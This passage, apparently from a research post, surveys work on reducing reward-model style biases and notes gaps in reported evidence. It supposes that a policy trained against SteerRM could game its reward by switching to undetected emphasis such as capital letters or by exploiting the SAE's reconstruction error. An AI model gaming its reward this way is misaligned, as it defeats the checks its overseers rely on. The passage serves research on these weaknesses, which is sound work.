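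*Reward Bias Substitution* also surveys 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reports enough to establish a clean success. Twelve measure an improvement after training or selection but don't report what happened to a stated set of other styles. None measures the trained model's confidence.

Nobody appears to have published results from training a policy with SteerRM, HARVE or mechanistic reward shaping. Such a test may matter most for SteerRM, because a chat model could learn to produce emphasis that its ten suppressed features don't detect, such as capital letters instead of bold type. The model could also learn to exploit the SAE's reconstruction error, and selecting from hundreds of responses would tend to favor those whose scores the error raises.
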